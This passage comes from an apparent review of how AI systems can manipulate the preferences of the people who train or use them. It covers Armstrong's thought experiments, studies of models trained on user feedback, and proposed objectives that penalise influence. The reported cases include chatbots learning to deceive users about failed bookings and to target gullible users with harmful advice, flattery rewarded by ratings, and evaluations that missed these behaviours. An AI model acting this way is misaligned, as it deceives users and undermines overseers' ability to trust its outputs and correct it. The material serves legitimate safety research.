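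Being uninfluenceable is not enough to make a process good. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Reward function learning*, points out that if "find out what the adult wants and do it" is uninfluenceable, so is "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI that is certain from the start that its task is to maximise how much its teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because nothing the AI does can alter this reward function, yet the AI still has an incentive to drug the teacher. An uninfluenceable process prevents the AI from manipulating its conclusion about what the person wants, but does not remove the incentive to manipulate the person if the reward function depends on their state of mind.

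### What the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI is told to maximise the reward function that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what the envelope contains. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. Their method would instead have the instruction refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still write whatever it likes, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

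Formally, the designers pick a default policy π₀ and define the right reward function in each environment by what the original process would have learned under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The researchers tested this on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south, while the father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 by the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 by the doctor's, and each move costs 0.1. A standard agent believes the first parent it asks, and treats the two careers as equally likely until then. The default policy for the counterfactual agent is to walk to the mother, so its reward function is whatever she would say. Its scores also serve as the yardstick:

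| What the agent believes | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, comes back, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father and follows the answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
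| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent's visit to the mother tells it nothing new, since it already knows what she will say. It goes because it adopts the banker's reward function only once it hears her answer. It avoids asking in the second row for the same reason. Both parents would say doctor, but until one of them does, the agent counts the money at half its value, which gives it 4.9 by its own calculation.

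In the third row, the counterfactual agent does better because the researchers decided that the mother is right, and they could equally have chosen the father. The second row is better evidence because the parents agree. An AI that avoids questions with inconvenient answers would be a problem for any overseer, and this behaviour arose without anyone programming it.

For a real overseer, the counterfactual question would be what they would have wanted without the AI, which resembles the inaction baseline. Unlike the mother's answer, this may be hard to define, let alone discover. In a discussion below *Reward function learning*, Armstrong explains that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns about them, they learn about themselves, and they form new preferences. These effects are hard to separate, and Armstrong considers the third essential, because people's existing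 preferences are too vague and contradictory to act on. An AI could also use this third effect to manipulate people. A strict counterfactual rule would ignore any preference someone formed by thinking the matter through with the AI's help.

The rule also makes the learning process harder to correct. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other benefits. The same test applies to consent, where it checks whether the AI's own choices determine if someone will say yes.

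### The heroin model

An AI can treat a person's preferences as a fixed fact about the world and still change them by its actions. In Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an AI either forces heroin on someone or leaves them alone. The person can then react in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. They will desperately seek more if the AI forces heroin on them, and moderately avoid it otherwise.

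The AI is trying to learn the person's utility function, which plays the same role here as a reward function. A simple one might be "strongly dislikes heroin", which gives −2 if the AI forces heroin on the person and +2 if it doesn't. "Mildly dislikes heroin" gives −1 and +1. The AI also considers conditional utility functions, such as "likes heroin a lot if someone has forced it on them, and mildly dislikes it otherwise", which gives +2 if the AI forces heroin on the person and +1 if it doesn't.

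At first the AI knows little about people except that they generally consider heroin bad. It gives a probability of 45 per cent each to a strong and a mild dislike. Even if all the remaining 10 per cent went to a strong liking, forcing heroin would have an expected utility of

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15,

and leaving the person alone would have +1.15. The AI leaves the person alone.

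The AI then learns how people actually react. It assumes the person is rational, meaning they always do what their utility function favours. Of the utility functions it considers, only the conditional one fits both reactions. The AI's predictions are now perfect, but its behaviour is much worse than before. It values forcing heroin on the person at 2 and leaving them alone at 1, so it forces heroin on them.

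If an AI forces heroin on someone and they then seek more, we would say that the drug overrode what they wanted. On that view, anyone would seek more after being forced to take it, whatever they had wanted before, so the craving isn't evidence of their original preferences. But the AI can't discover this by watching them, because a complicated enough utility function will make any behaviour look rational. It instead infers that the person always had a preference for more heroin if given some.

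### The same utility minus 1,000

A commenter on *Heroin model* replied that the AI's behaviour is undefined. The person never decides whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't distinguish the conditional utility function from an otherwise identical one that subtracts 1,000 whenever the AI uses force. Both predict that the person will desperately seek heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly avoid it otherwise. But forcing heroin is worth 2 under the first function and −998 under the second, so whether the AI does it depends on which function it considered more likely before seeing any evidence.

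The commenter also suggested that people's actions might be evidence of what they prefer. If people can affect whether an event happens, a rational person will try to cause it if they want it and prevent it if they don't. If they never try either, the AI should treat both outcomes as about equally good and will have no incentive to interfere.

Armstrong agreed that anyone comparing utility functions has to put them on a common scale, and said the model originally had one. The AI was supposed to judge how large a reward was by how hard the person later worked for it, so desperate seeking would indicate a high reward. The commenter asked why it wouldn't instead indicate that going without heroin had become very unpleasant. Armstrong called this a good point. Another commenter, on a different copy of the post, imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal. People would seek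 it just as desperately, even though the first dose did them no good.

The reply refutes the claim that an AI which assumes people are rational will force heroin on them. The AI would do so only under a further assumption about how to compare life with the drug to life without it, and the one Armstrong chose is doubtful. But the reply doesn't show that such an AI is safe. If a person's behaviour doesn't settle the comparison, only the designers' assumptions protect that person, and it would be a mistake for designers to assume that a stronger craving means a stronger preference.

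The commenter's own rule is better, and it works well when people know what is coming. Most people would fight off someone with a syringe, which is clear evidence that they don't want the injection. The rule works less well for the diner who hears an occasional remark about pizza. The diner neither invites nor resists the remarks, because they don't seem important, so an AI following the rule would conclude that the diner doesn't mind either way. It would then have no reason to change the diner's taste or to avoid changing it.

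Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a version of the problem in which no reward can be higher than 1 or lower than −1. They begin with a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and naively concludes from the sales that people really like the products. A more careful AI might think it very unlikely that the new wish is genuine, but that may not be enough. Suppose the best it can do by someone's original preferences is 0.6. It could instead give them a new wish that is trivially easy to satisfy, worth the full 1 if genuine, and it thinks the chance of this is 1 per cent. If the change hardly disturbs the rest of the person's life, so that the original preferences still score 0.598, the expected total is

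0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.598 ≈ 0.602,

and the AI makes the change. If the original preferences would fall to 0.5, the total is 0.505 and the AI doesn't. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The limit on rewards stops anyone from subtracting 1,000, but not from subtracting a half, so even here the result depends on an assumption about what the new wish is worth. The example does suggest that small, harmless-looking changes would be the first to slip through.

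### Why more observation does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't infer what a person wants from behavioural data alone, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The AI sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy.

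Someone who orders lasagne every night may want it and be good at getting what they want, may hate it and always choose what they least want, or may have no preferences about food and order it out of habit. All three explanations predict every future order equally well.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "this person always does what they want". A realistic explanation also has to specify when and how badly people go wrong. In addition, reversing both parts of any realistic explanation, the person's wants and how they act on them, gives a person with the opposite wants who always acts against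 them, and this explanation is about as simple as the original. The argument that realistic explanations are more complex is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The argument about reversal is better supported, since it only requires a programming language in which it is easy to put a minus sign in front of something.

Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior and still lead an AI to do opposite things for that person. An AI that infers someone drinks coffee because they like it will bring more, while one that infers they would rather manage without it will help them cut down. In physics, by contrast, a choice between theories with identical predictions would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts,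 which engineers could use just as well as Einstein's.

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One example is that heroin overrides what a person wants. With suitable assumptions, an observer can learn about preferences by watching behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the most it can hope to learn is which kind of film the viewer likes best. If the viewer also comes to choose better options more often, according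 to a known formula, the observer can work out how much the viewer likes each kind, apart from a constant that has to be set by convention.

Both results assume that the viewer has one true reward function that never changes. A list of films watched doesn't show whether the viewer discovered a love of thrillers or acquired it from the recommender, so the observer would infer the same fixed taste either way.

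No set of assumptions about people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error can change the conclusion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors the standard methods tolerate. They observe that a slightly wrong model of behaviour might give a mostly accurate reward function or a badly wrong one. An AI that can influence people makes the problem harder, because it may be able to move them into situations where the model is wrong.

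### Fanatics and yes-men

If an AI can gain by changing what people want, one might expect it to produce people with some particular, easily satisfied desire. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, from the same series of posts as *Heroin model*, calls them engineered fanatics. Suppose the AI's task is to maximise whichever utility function the person agrees to:

R = Σ_u (u if the person agrees to u, otherwise 0).

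Suppose the AI could get a reward of 3 if the person agrees to care about art, 5 for health and 9 for collecting stamps. It would then get the most reward by turning the person into a fanatical stamp collector.

This suggests a way to detect manipulation. If small changes to the AI's objective lead to people who want very different things, the AI is probably shaping them. For example, if we multiply the utility for art by four, so that it now yields 12, an AI that can't influence the person should act as before, since someone who cares about health will still want health. But a manipulative AI will now make the person love art.

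The test fails if the AI makes people agreeable instead. An agreeable person accepts whatever the AI proposes, which is stamps under the first set of numbers and art under the second. The AI changes the person in the same way both times, so comparing the two people reveals nothing. Agreeableness is also useful under many other objectives, and the AI does not have to change the person again when circumstances make a different goal easier.

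It is harder to notice that an AI has made someone agree with whatever it recommends than that it has made them fanatical about stamps. Friends will notice the stamps, but a person who always agrees with the AI may look like someone with ordinary tastes who has found a very good assistant. One possible test is to tell the person that the AI now recommends the opposite and see whether they agree again. But people who have good reason to trust an adviser also change their minds when the adviser does, so a second yes would be only weak evidence of manipulation.

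## Experiments with evaluators whom the AI can influence

Since 2024, researchers have trained and tested language models in situations that share some features with the imaginary cases of the fanatical stamp collector and the yes-man. To fully confirm the worry, researchers would have to observe three things in the same people: an AI changes what they value, they rate it more highly as a result, and training on their ratings reinforces the behavior that changed them. So far, the evidence mostly covers these steps separately.

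### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and at first gave very few harmful answers. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, and used the updated model in the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from ratings of individual replies without comparing pairs.

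Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who talked about wanting to take drugs or steal and who hoped for support, and it was agreeing with users' political opinions, however extreme. In another setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, and sometimes to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

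Many people who seek help would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a set of users of whom only 2 per cent would. The background text included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage drug use among the 2 per cent and give everyone else sound advice. It also learned to tell the groups apart when the text contained nothing about gullibility. A developer who read a hundred of these conversations at random would find about two that looked wrong.

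The researchers tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, those tests often showed no change, and they did not detect the targeting of the 2 per cent at all. The second safeguard, using another model to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

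Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before answering, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These results show changed ratings more than changed preferences. The users in the therapy conversations wanted encouragement from the start, and the model only learned to identify them. In the setting closest to Bob's case, the user can't decide whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. If the simulated user then tried it, they had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Here an influenced user does reward the influence, but the researchers wrote the good experience into the simulation and call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten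 steps, but training became too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two steps had. Their work therefore provides little evidence about slow influence that increases reward only over a long horizon.

### An update that users liked

In 2025, ratings from real users helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

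OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the flattery in check. ChatGPT's new memory feature made the flattery stronger, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it because users in trials rated it well, so the company was relying on users' approval to check a model it had trained partly on users' approval.

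The users supplied the training signal, so this is good evidence that ratings can train flattery into a model. It is much weaker evidence that the model changed anyone's preferences, because the users may have enjoyed flattery all along. Many of them also complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Evidently the model hadn't changed the standards by which plenty of people judged it.

### Higher approval without better answers

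When developers pay people to rate answers, the model is less able to target individual raters because it usually knows nothing about them. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary RLHF. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program.

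| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

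Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Each question had two possible answers, so the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and the programs passed the simple checks that people tend to run.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code behind these numbers and concludes that major bugs may explain much of the effect. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. They still agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people. A commenter on their post reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic. Until someone settles the disagreement, the table is weak evidence for how large the effect is under normal training.

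Even at face value, this finding shows a change in the evaluators' beliefs, not their preferences. They wanted correct answers throughout, but came to believe that wrong ones were correct. Their judgements also weren't used to train the model. The rewards came from other people's ratings or from automatic tests, and the evaluators saw only the result of that training.

### What users approve of in real conversations

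In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use by having language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One category covered users who hand value judgements over to the AI, in severe cases by systematically leaving moral questions to it. The other two covered distorted beliefs and value-laden actions that users delegate, such as having the AI write a breakup message. The classifications measure the potential for harm because a single conversation rarely reveals what someone values.

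Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases were far more common in some areas, and occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. Users asked questions like "am I wrong?", and Claude called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told the users to leave them, which the users seldom objected to.

Some users sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then regretted it and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent. The researchers found no case in this sample where the AI had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgement, but they warn against concluding that there were none.

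The warning is important because the method depends heavily on users recognising the harm. People who regret a message still hold the values that make it a mistake. Someone whose values had shifted to fit the AI's advice would have nothing to regret, and the classifiers would probably classify them as satisfied. The regretted messages are therefore evidence that the AI influenced users' actions, but if anything they are evidence against a lasting change in those users' values.

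User ratings show a similar pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having acted or made value judgements against their own values. Users thus seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm, but higher ratings in some cases where they don't notice it.

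This is only a correlation. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass the incentive on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts that invite the AI to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how often the chosen answers took over the user's judgement. Raw thumbs-up data would have suggested a stronger incentive to give such answers, so the other parts of the reward matter, as they did with GPT-4o.

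### How much people change their minds anyway

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 6 to 20 per cent of answers to identical cases changed without AI influence, which is the best available baseline for moral judgements. The repeated cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise the cases.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's 60 choices in a session. Models from different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions increased. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent group. In three of four tests, the models also did worse for the least consistent group the further ahead they predicted. An AI trained on someone's moral judgements can therefore become out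 of date within two weeks, even if it hasn't influenced anyone.

Suppose 1,000 people answer the same moral question before and after using an assistant for a month. If they change their answers as often as the participants in the kidney study, between 60 and 200 of them will answer differently the second time even without the assistant's influence. An assistant that targeted 2 per cent of its users, as the one in the simulation did, and changed all their minds would add only 20. A comparison group would help, because ordinary changes should mostly cancel out if they go in both directions, whereas influence may push people one way. But 20 extra changes would still be easy to miss, especially if the assistant pushed different users in different directions.

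The kidney study followed members of the public over days as they decided hypothetical cases. People's judgements might change more over months or years. A participant who starts to consider fewer characteristics may have worked out what matters or may just want to finish, and the study can't separate these explanations. Developers would face the same ambiguity in an overseer's ratings, even if they had years of them.

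### Assistants with a hidden aim

Other researchers have tested how an assistant with a secret goal affects people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consider imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, and others had one that secretly promoted a harmful option. Some of the assistants with this secret goal also had a list of psychological tactics.

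In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant, and in 28 or 36 per cent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional problems, they did so in about 42 per cent of cases with a manipulative assistant and about 13 per cent with the neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of tactics made no significant difference to these choices, so the hidden goal alone was enough to influence them. At least three quarters of people in every group found their assistant helpful.

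Of these experiments with real people, this one comes closest to measuring changed preferences, because participants rated the harmful options higher afterwards. But preferences between products depend on beliefs about them, and the assistant with the tactics sometimes made up information. One of the harmful options was a product that did not exist, and someone who learned this would presumably lose interest in it. A change in beliefs explains the higher ratings at least as well as a change in what people wanted from their money.

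*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday requests for advice, such as those about loneliness or investing. The 1,035 participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o, which had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none. Some statements were close to value judgements, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", but most were about facts.

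The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction. That average is hard to interpret because people rarely place a slider in the same spot twice, and the typical net change was close to zero. Shen and colleagues also applied existing tools for detecting manipulative or unethical tactics in text, and the results had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had any, with a correlation of 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, although their predictions were typically off by about 15 points. Removing manipulative phrases from an assistant's answers may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

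Telling people about the manipulation while it happens may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface, DISARM, that does this. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marks each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Clicking the tag highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, an explanation of how it may work on the user, and the hidden aim it may serve.

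All 488 participants talked to an assistant with a harmful aim, but only about half had the interface. Belief in the statement that the assistant was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 among participants without the interface, and by 3.3 among those with it. In the e-book experiment, by contrast, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. Explaining how a particular sentence influences the reader may help, but the researchers tested all the interface's features together and can't tell which ones mattered.

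The interface was assigned at random, so the 12-point difference is fairly solid, at least for beliefs reported right after one conversation. The 15.3 figure is less solid because participants talked about topics on which they had given especially low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has happened in between. No group had an honest assistant, so it is unknown whether the interface would also make people reject good advice.

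A bigger obstacle is that DISARM got its labels from the assistant, which had to write down its tactic and aim before each reply. When the researchers used a separate language model to find the tactics in the text, it hardly ever agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. An assistant that has learned to flatter users from their ratings may have no plan to write down, and the reasoning that Williams and colleagues examined mostly gave kind motives for harmful advice.

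Even with the interface, participants went along with the assistant in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Those who resisted mostly argued about the content or asked for something more specific. The participants responded this way even though they had just read an explanation of manipulation. An overseer who was looking for it might do better.

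### How much of the loop anyone has observed

The studies differ in what changed and in whether the people affected also supplied the training signal:

| Source | What changed | Did the people affected train the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Ratings, and in one setting users' choices | Yes, but they were simulated |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | The model's behaviour, which users in trials rated well | Yes, users as a group |
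| Wen and colleagues (disputed) | Beliefs about which answers were correct | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Some beliefs and actions; ratings were also higher where the potential for harm was | Not established |
| Keswani and colleagues | Moral judgements, without AI influence | No, their answers only trained models to predict them |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choices and stated preferences, perhaps through beliefs | No |
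| Shen and colleagues | Beliefs | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Beliefs | No |

None of these studies observed the full loop in real people. There is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery and, in simulation, targeted manipulation, and that an assistant can shift people's beliefs and choices for a short time when instructed to. The evidence is weakest for the step that distinguishes preference change from deception, in which people come to value different things and then reward the system for it. Only the simulated conversations about smoking and similar habits include anything like this step, and the researchers built it into the simulation.

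The gap exists partly because a direct test would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Researchers would have to measure people's values, let them use an assistant for months, retrain it repeatedly on their ratings, and compare them with people whose ratings were never used. Williams and colleagues note that even their much shorter experiment would have been very costly with real users and might have raised ethical problems. They also point out that some companies already retrain chatbots on user feedback. Such a company has most of the data for the test, but it would also need to ask its users repeatedly what they value.

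## Objectives and limits meant to remove the incentive to influence

Support for proposals to remove an AI system's incentive to influence people comes mostly from mathematics and simulation. Some proposals change whose preferences are used to score the system's actions. Others limit how far the system may shift people's preferences from what they would otherwise have become.

### Scoring by preferences the AI has not touched

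An AI can't raise its score by changing someone's preferences if the changed preferences play no part in the score. Scoring by the person's initial preferences meets this condition, but it holds people to wishes they may have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing, weighting each possibility by its probability. A therapy chatbot trained this way would not hold Charlie to unhealthy ways of thinking that he would have come to question anyway.

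The AI may still influence people as a side effect. Left alone, Derek would go on dreaming of being a poet, so his assistant still pushes him into a life he will hate. In the clickbait example, the system scores its options by the standard of a reader who has seen only ordinary news and still trusts the site. By that standard, ten pieces of clickbait earn 80 points and ten news articles earn 50, so the system chooses clickbait. The real reader would be disillusioned after the first piece and would give the clickbait only 26.

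Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a similar idea using diagrams of cause and effect. Arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. For a single decision, an AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. People's preferences are a typical case. The method deletes the arrows through which the AI's action could affect the delicate part, and then looks for the action a that maximises

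E[ U(a, Z_ā) ].

Here U is the total reward, and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed if the AI had taken some default action ā. Everything else develops as it would after action a.

In their simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way.

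The method removes a reason to influence people but doesn't forbid influencing them. The lasagne robot would gain nothing from its remarks about pizza, because they helped it only by changing the diner's taste. But if it often served lasagne because it cooks lasagne well, the diner might still come to like lasagne out of habit.

Removing the incentive is enough only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten topics, in which users grew more interested in the topics they saw. Three versions of the method slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. An accurate recommender often shows people their favourite topic, which strengthens the preference, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A recommender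 with no incentive to radicalise someone may still do so if the articles that interest them most are radicalising.

The method also depends on knowing how a person's preferences would have developed after an action the AI didn't take. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal the effect the method needs, so developers have to add assumptions or build a simulation they trust.

### An ideal self, or a single step

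Developers could instead choose one set of preferences as the right one and score everything by it. For someone who drinks too much, they might choose the preferences the person has when sober. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" in this category. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This kind of objective is sound if the developers choose well. But nobody can put a person into an ideal state like Yudkowsky's and ask for ratings, so the developers have to guess what that person would say. A self the person can actually reach is easier to consult, but the developers may choose the wrong one, and the AI may still lead the person away from it, as it would if they chose the Derek who longs to be a poet.

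Another option is to let the current self score the AI, but have the AI consider only the next step. This is meant to remove the incentive to change people for better scores later, but some influence, such as flattery and clickbait, raises the score immediately. Such a system can also make someone else's influence permanent. It doesn't show the original Bob conspiracy theories, because that would lower its next score. But if a friend converts him, it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him converted. If the system had done nothing, he would have returned to his old self. It is also less useful, because much of what people want from an assistant takes more than one step.

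### Limiting the distance from a baseline

The strictest limit forbids any influence at all. In the notation of the dynamic-reward model, the AI has to

maximise E_π [ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

subject to P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The first line is ordinary current-self scoring. The second requires the person's cognitive states to develop with the same probabilities as under the inaction baseline. Under this constraint, the AI can't gain by changing who does the scoring, which was the main danger of letting the current self decide.

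Because the probabilities must match exactly, even a small chance of slightly changing someone's outlook breaks the rule. A tutor couldn't teach anything that the pupil wouldn't have learned anyway. Even a meal might be ruled out, since a cognitive state in the broad sense includes being hungry or full. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, inaction is the only policy recommended under this objective.

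A softer approach is to penalize influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model infers people's preferences and predicts how a different recommender would change them, so developers can check for unwanted changes before releasing it.

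They then train the new recommender to choose items that score well by three sets of preferences at once:

E[ Σ_t ( x_t · u_t + ν₁ x_t · u_0 + ν₂ x_t · u_t^rnd ) ].

The vector x_t describes the item a user picks at time t, and its product with each preference vector measures how well the item suits those preferences. The user's actual preferences are u_t, their initial ones are u_0, and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations are u_t^rnd. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two count. If both weights are 1, an item that scores 9 on preferences the system has changed, but only 2 and 3 on the other two sets, totals 14. An item that scores 6 on all three totals 18, so changing the user's preferences is no longer worthwhile.

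The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose tastes were directions on a circle. The users began near 130 degrees but behaved more predictably elsewhere, especially around 270 degrees, which gave a recommender a reason to move them. With equal weights, the average total scores over a user's history were:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
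|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences to one region, far from their original tastes. It satisfied their new preferences best, but its choices had slightly negative value by the other two standards. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to the original ones, but it reduced engagement, measured by current preferences, by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

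The sum of 16.1 adds up the three quantities that the recommender was trained to increase, so it is evidence that training worked in the simulation, but not that the resulting preferences were better for anyone. That sum also comes from a recommender trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalty still helped, raising the true sum from 3.4 to 15.5. But the model estimated the sum without the penalty at 7.2, which made the more manipulative recommender look about twice as good as it was.

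### A budget for influence

A developer may not want to trade influence against engagement at all, since a large enough gain in engagement could then pay for any amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits instead, on the grounds that people's preferences naturally change and only large or rapid changes driven by the system are worrying. Let π_0 be a baseline policy and d a measure of distance. The AI's influence at time t is the distance between the preferences expected under its policy π and those expected under the baseline:

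Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t] ).

The AI may use only policies for which

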